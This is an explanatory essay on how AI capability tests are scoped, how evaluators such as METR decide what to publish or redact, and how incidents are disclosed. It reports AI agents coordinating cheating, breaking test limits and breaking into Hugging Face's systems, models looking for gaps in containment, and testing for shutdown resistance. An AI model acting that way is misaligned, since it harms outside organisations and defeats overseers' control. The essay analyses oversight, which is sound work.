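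Checking that tasks are solvable takes little effort and seems clearly worthwhile. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to complete within its intended limits. But AISI found that models also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so better tasks won't be enough. The instructions had named the simulated networks the models could attack, but according to OpenAI, they didn't specify how the models could and couldn't use the open internet. Testers should specify this, though they can't rely on a model to obey.

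These measures mostly leave the decision with the organisations that want the test to go ahead. A developer and a tester can agree on a scope convenient to both, and outsiders have no say. AISI said it intended to have METR independently review its incident, and Irregular is preparing a paper on safer practice. AISI hopes best practice will later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

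### Biosafety levels and ethics boards

Biologists have long had rules for dangerous experiments. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from level 1 for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill to level 4 for viruses such as Ebola. The level depends on the organism and on what the researchers plan to do with it. AI testers could similarly require more protection for a model with tools and no safeguards than for one that only answers questions. Before the July incidents, RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, took a step towards such rules by consulting 39 experts and developing a matrix that relates the kinds of access outside testers have to the risks involved.

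The comparison with biosafety levels works less well when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Biologists usually know roughly what an organism can do before they choose a level, whereas a capability test is supposed to find that out. They can also handle an unfamiliar organism under strict containment and relax the rules once they understand it. This is harder with a model, because strict containment can hide what it can do by depriving it of tools and information, whereas it doesn't hide how deadly a virus is. A low score in a sealed environment is therefore a poor reason to relax the containment. Unlike a virus, a model might also look for gaps in the containment or work out who is testing it.

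An ethics board is a group outside the research team that can refuse permission, which the new rules mostly lack. But these boards mainly protect people who take part in a study. In the example, the main danger is that a participant might later misuse what they learned, and under US federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research. Boards also normally approve a plan in advance, and the models in July did things nobody had planned.

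Large medical trials have an independent committee that can stop a trial partway through. AI testers could do the same, but these committees usually meet every few months, and a model can break into a company's computers within a day or two. Anyone with the power to stop a test would have to be on duty while it runs.

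## What evaluators publish and what they withhold

After a test, someone has to decide what to publish. A full report might include working attacks from a hacking test, or details of a company's research that would help its competitors catch up. The company that supplied the model usually has a say in the decision, and sometimes a veto.

### Four reasons for withholding results

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as the details of an unfixed software flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software, citing a leap in hacking ability. Because Anthropic gave its reason publicly, outsiders could partly examine the claim. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in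 the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

A software flaw is mostly harmless once people install the fix, but instructions for growing a dangerous virus stay hazardous, so delaying their publication wouldn't make them safe. In both cases the danger is mainly in the methods and transcripts. Nobody could learn laboratory technique from a report that AI raised novices' success rate from 10% to 24%, although a criminal might learn which model to use.

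Evaluators also withhold material to protect the test from leaks, as ARC Prize does with its private games. This justifies hiding the tasks and any transcripts that reveal them, but not the score. Once the test is too easy to be useful, this justification no longer applies.

Trade secrecy protects a company's commercial position. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publicly share some information, such as details about computing power and training. Fear of speeding up rivals is often another reason to withhold the same information. A training method that halves costs is valuable to its owner, but if fast AI development is dangerous, spreading the method could also harm everyone else. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led a company to withhold something.

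Anthropic's August 2026 risk report withheld details that mattered to the public but would probably not have helped a competitor train a better model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. A factor of 2 was Anthropic's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration, so readers had good reason to want to know how close it was.

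### What each omission costs

| What the evaluator or company withholds | What an outside reader can't tell |
|---|---|
| That a test took place | Whether the published tests are only those with welcome results |
| The method | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
| The score | How close the result was to a threshold |
| The evidence | Whether the conclusion follows |
| The conclusion | Whether the people who saw everything were worried |

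Leaving out whole tests can do the most damage, because readers don't know that anything is missing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on any one test. A single reassuring result is then fairly good evidence. But a company that runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result has a

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

chance of being able to publish a reassuring one.

A company can also leave out evidence without marking the gap. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report from February. That report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including an internal survey and Anthropic's own tests of research ability. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this material out, but it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.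 It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

Scores can change after publication too. METR announced its March correction to its time horizons, so anyone who had quoted the old figures could learn that those figures were wrong. If an organisation replaces a score without announcing it, people will keep comparing new models with the outdated score.

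### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case of a published conclusion with most of its evidence removed. METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also thought that AI's help with research accounted for most of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data.

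Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR found no bottlenecks, but not how hard it looked or what it ruled out.

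This explanation is plausible for much of the material. A rival that learned which part of Anthropic's research had sped up most, and why, would know where to invest. But the published conclusion already gives rivals a strong reason to use AI in their research, so the redactions can protect only the details of how to do it.

The main evidence still public is a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that this score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not METR's choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only these figures couldn't rule out that the pace had barely changed.

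METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It listed the important evidence in a table and marked what it could and couldn't discuss. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might therefore have drawn a different conclusion from it.

### How a redaction statement helps

Its agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, a heavily redacted report could look complete, and readers of the November assessment might have thought that METR had drawn a bold conclusion from one uncertain benchmark trend.

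A redaction statement helps readers decide whether to judge the argument or the evaluator. Suppose the public evidence leaves a reader 50% confident that progress has doubled, and an evaluator who has seen the hidden evidence concludes that it has. If the evaluator would reach this conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the reader's confidence should rise to

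0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

When redactions remove important parts of an evaluator's reasoning, the reader mainly has to estimate how reliable the evaluator is, from its record, its independence and the access it had. If an evaluator endorses 60% of correct conclusions and 40% of incorrect ones, its endorsement should raise a reader's confidence in a conclusion from 50% only to 60%. If the redactions didn't matter, the reader can check the reasoning directly and needs to trust the evaluator only to report the facts honestly.

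METR's report with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face breach is closer to the second situation. According to its redaction statement, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where marked in the report. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that a careful reader would be able to interpret the report about as well as she could.

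| | Hugging Face breach, August 2026 | Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days | About 11 weeks of internal data, plus interviews |
| Main limit on the investigation | OpenAI defined the period in scope | Anthropic could decline individual requests |
| Important redactions | None beyond those marked | Most of the most informative evidence |

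The less censored report thus came from the narrower investigation. A redaction statement covers what investigators saw but couldn't publish, not what they never saw. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the investigators had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. They had also used AI to analyse the transcripts, including a model that had taken part in the bad behaviour and would have been well placed to hide something. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI twice let the investigators come back for more information when their original access proved insufficient.

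Evaluators can also help readers by listing the kinds of material they removed. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR explained that the redactions covered details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust that claim, but they can judge whether the listed items sound important.

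### Who learned of the July incidents, and when

Some information is valuable mainly if people get it quickly. The Hugging Face breach became public in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7–13 | OpenAI's agents coordinate their cheating and the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 19 | OpenAI starts its investigation |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| August 26 | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood Research, publish detailed reports |

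According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face, the victim, had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI went public quickly once it knew about the breach, and the later reports were substantial. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the independent one at 91. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that OpenAI had something to disclose earlier, which could have helped other companies that tested similar models.

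Some outsiders waited much longer. Anthropic didn't discover its models' January 2026 intrusion until after the July disclosures, so the affected organisation could not have learned the cause for at least half a year.

Legal deadlines would not have shortened most of these delays. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). These deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI disclosed the breach about two days after it began to investigate, soon enough to meet either deadline. The longer delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

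An incident must also fall within the law's definition. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would set a 15-day deadline across the United States, exempts events during red-teaming or other structured testing. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the model has escaped, but a developer could instead rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

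Some exemption makes sense. To see whether a model resists shutdown, testers may tell it that they are about to shut it down. Any resistance is a test result, and a developer that had to report every such case might run fewer tests. The exemption could instead be limited to events whose effects stay inside the test environment, so that it covers resistance to a staged shutdown but not a break-in at another company.

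Even a reported incident might stay secret, because the bill exempts nonpublic information in these reports from freedom of information laws. In Britain, the rules were unclear even to the politicians who oversee the field. Six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the minister for AI, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

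### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify, so independent investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. In her view, publication would help companies learn from each other, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share detailed information with competitors in private. Outside scientists could also join the debate. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain from faster progress than company employees do.

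Cotra also argues that published evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators, which seems the most important of the three arguments. If a company hires a careless or friendly evaluator and publishes only the verdict, outsiders have almost no way to notice. Other experts can find the mistakes if the evaluator has to explain its evidence and methods.

The best argument for secrecy is that publication is irreversible. If Anthropic has found out how to double its pace with AI, a full report could help every other developer do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. Evaluators also depend on companies' cooperation, and a company that expected them to publish all its secrets might refuse them access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

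This argument is much stronger for technical methods than for scores and conclusions. It also doesn't justify withholding evidence from people who can keep it confidential, an issue that arose in the British Parliament. On December 4, 2026, White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote to the chair of the business committee that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

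The chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, recognised the case for withholding such material from publication but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since each new reader adds some risk, but it had already accepted this risk with METR's staff and described METR's findings as serious. A legislature is also better placed than a nonprofit to act on those findings.

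### Options between the two

Trusted reviewers can see information that the public can't. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent experts with no equity in the company. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though Chan and Huamani report that it accepts free access to companies' models.

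The company still chooses its reviewers and can stop inviting them, so an evaluator that expects to need access again has some reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money. Reviewers can partly counter this pressure by assessing the company's redactions, as METR did in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Public objections to unjustified redactions give the company a reason to redact less.

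Delayed release works well for software flaws, which people can fix in the meantime, but less well for evidence about the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier. If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month delay hides what used to be a year of progress, and governments might have to make important decisions in that time. Setting the release date in advance would at least stop the company from extending the delay whenever the evidence was inconvenient.

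Evaluators can also write separate confidential and public versions of a report. METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the public version and includes a redaction statement.

When a company writes both the public and private versions of a report, the public one may be more reassuring. Someone who has read both can warn the public, but the warning may come late. Anthropic published its risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the public version understated the acceleration, but the review did not appear until November 5, five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold.
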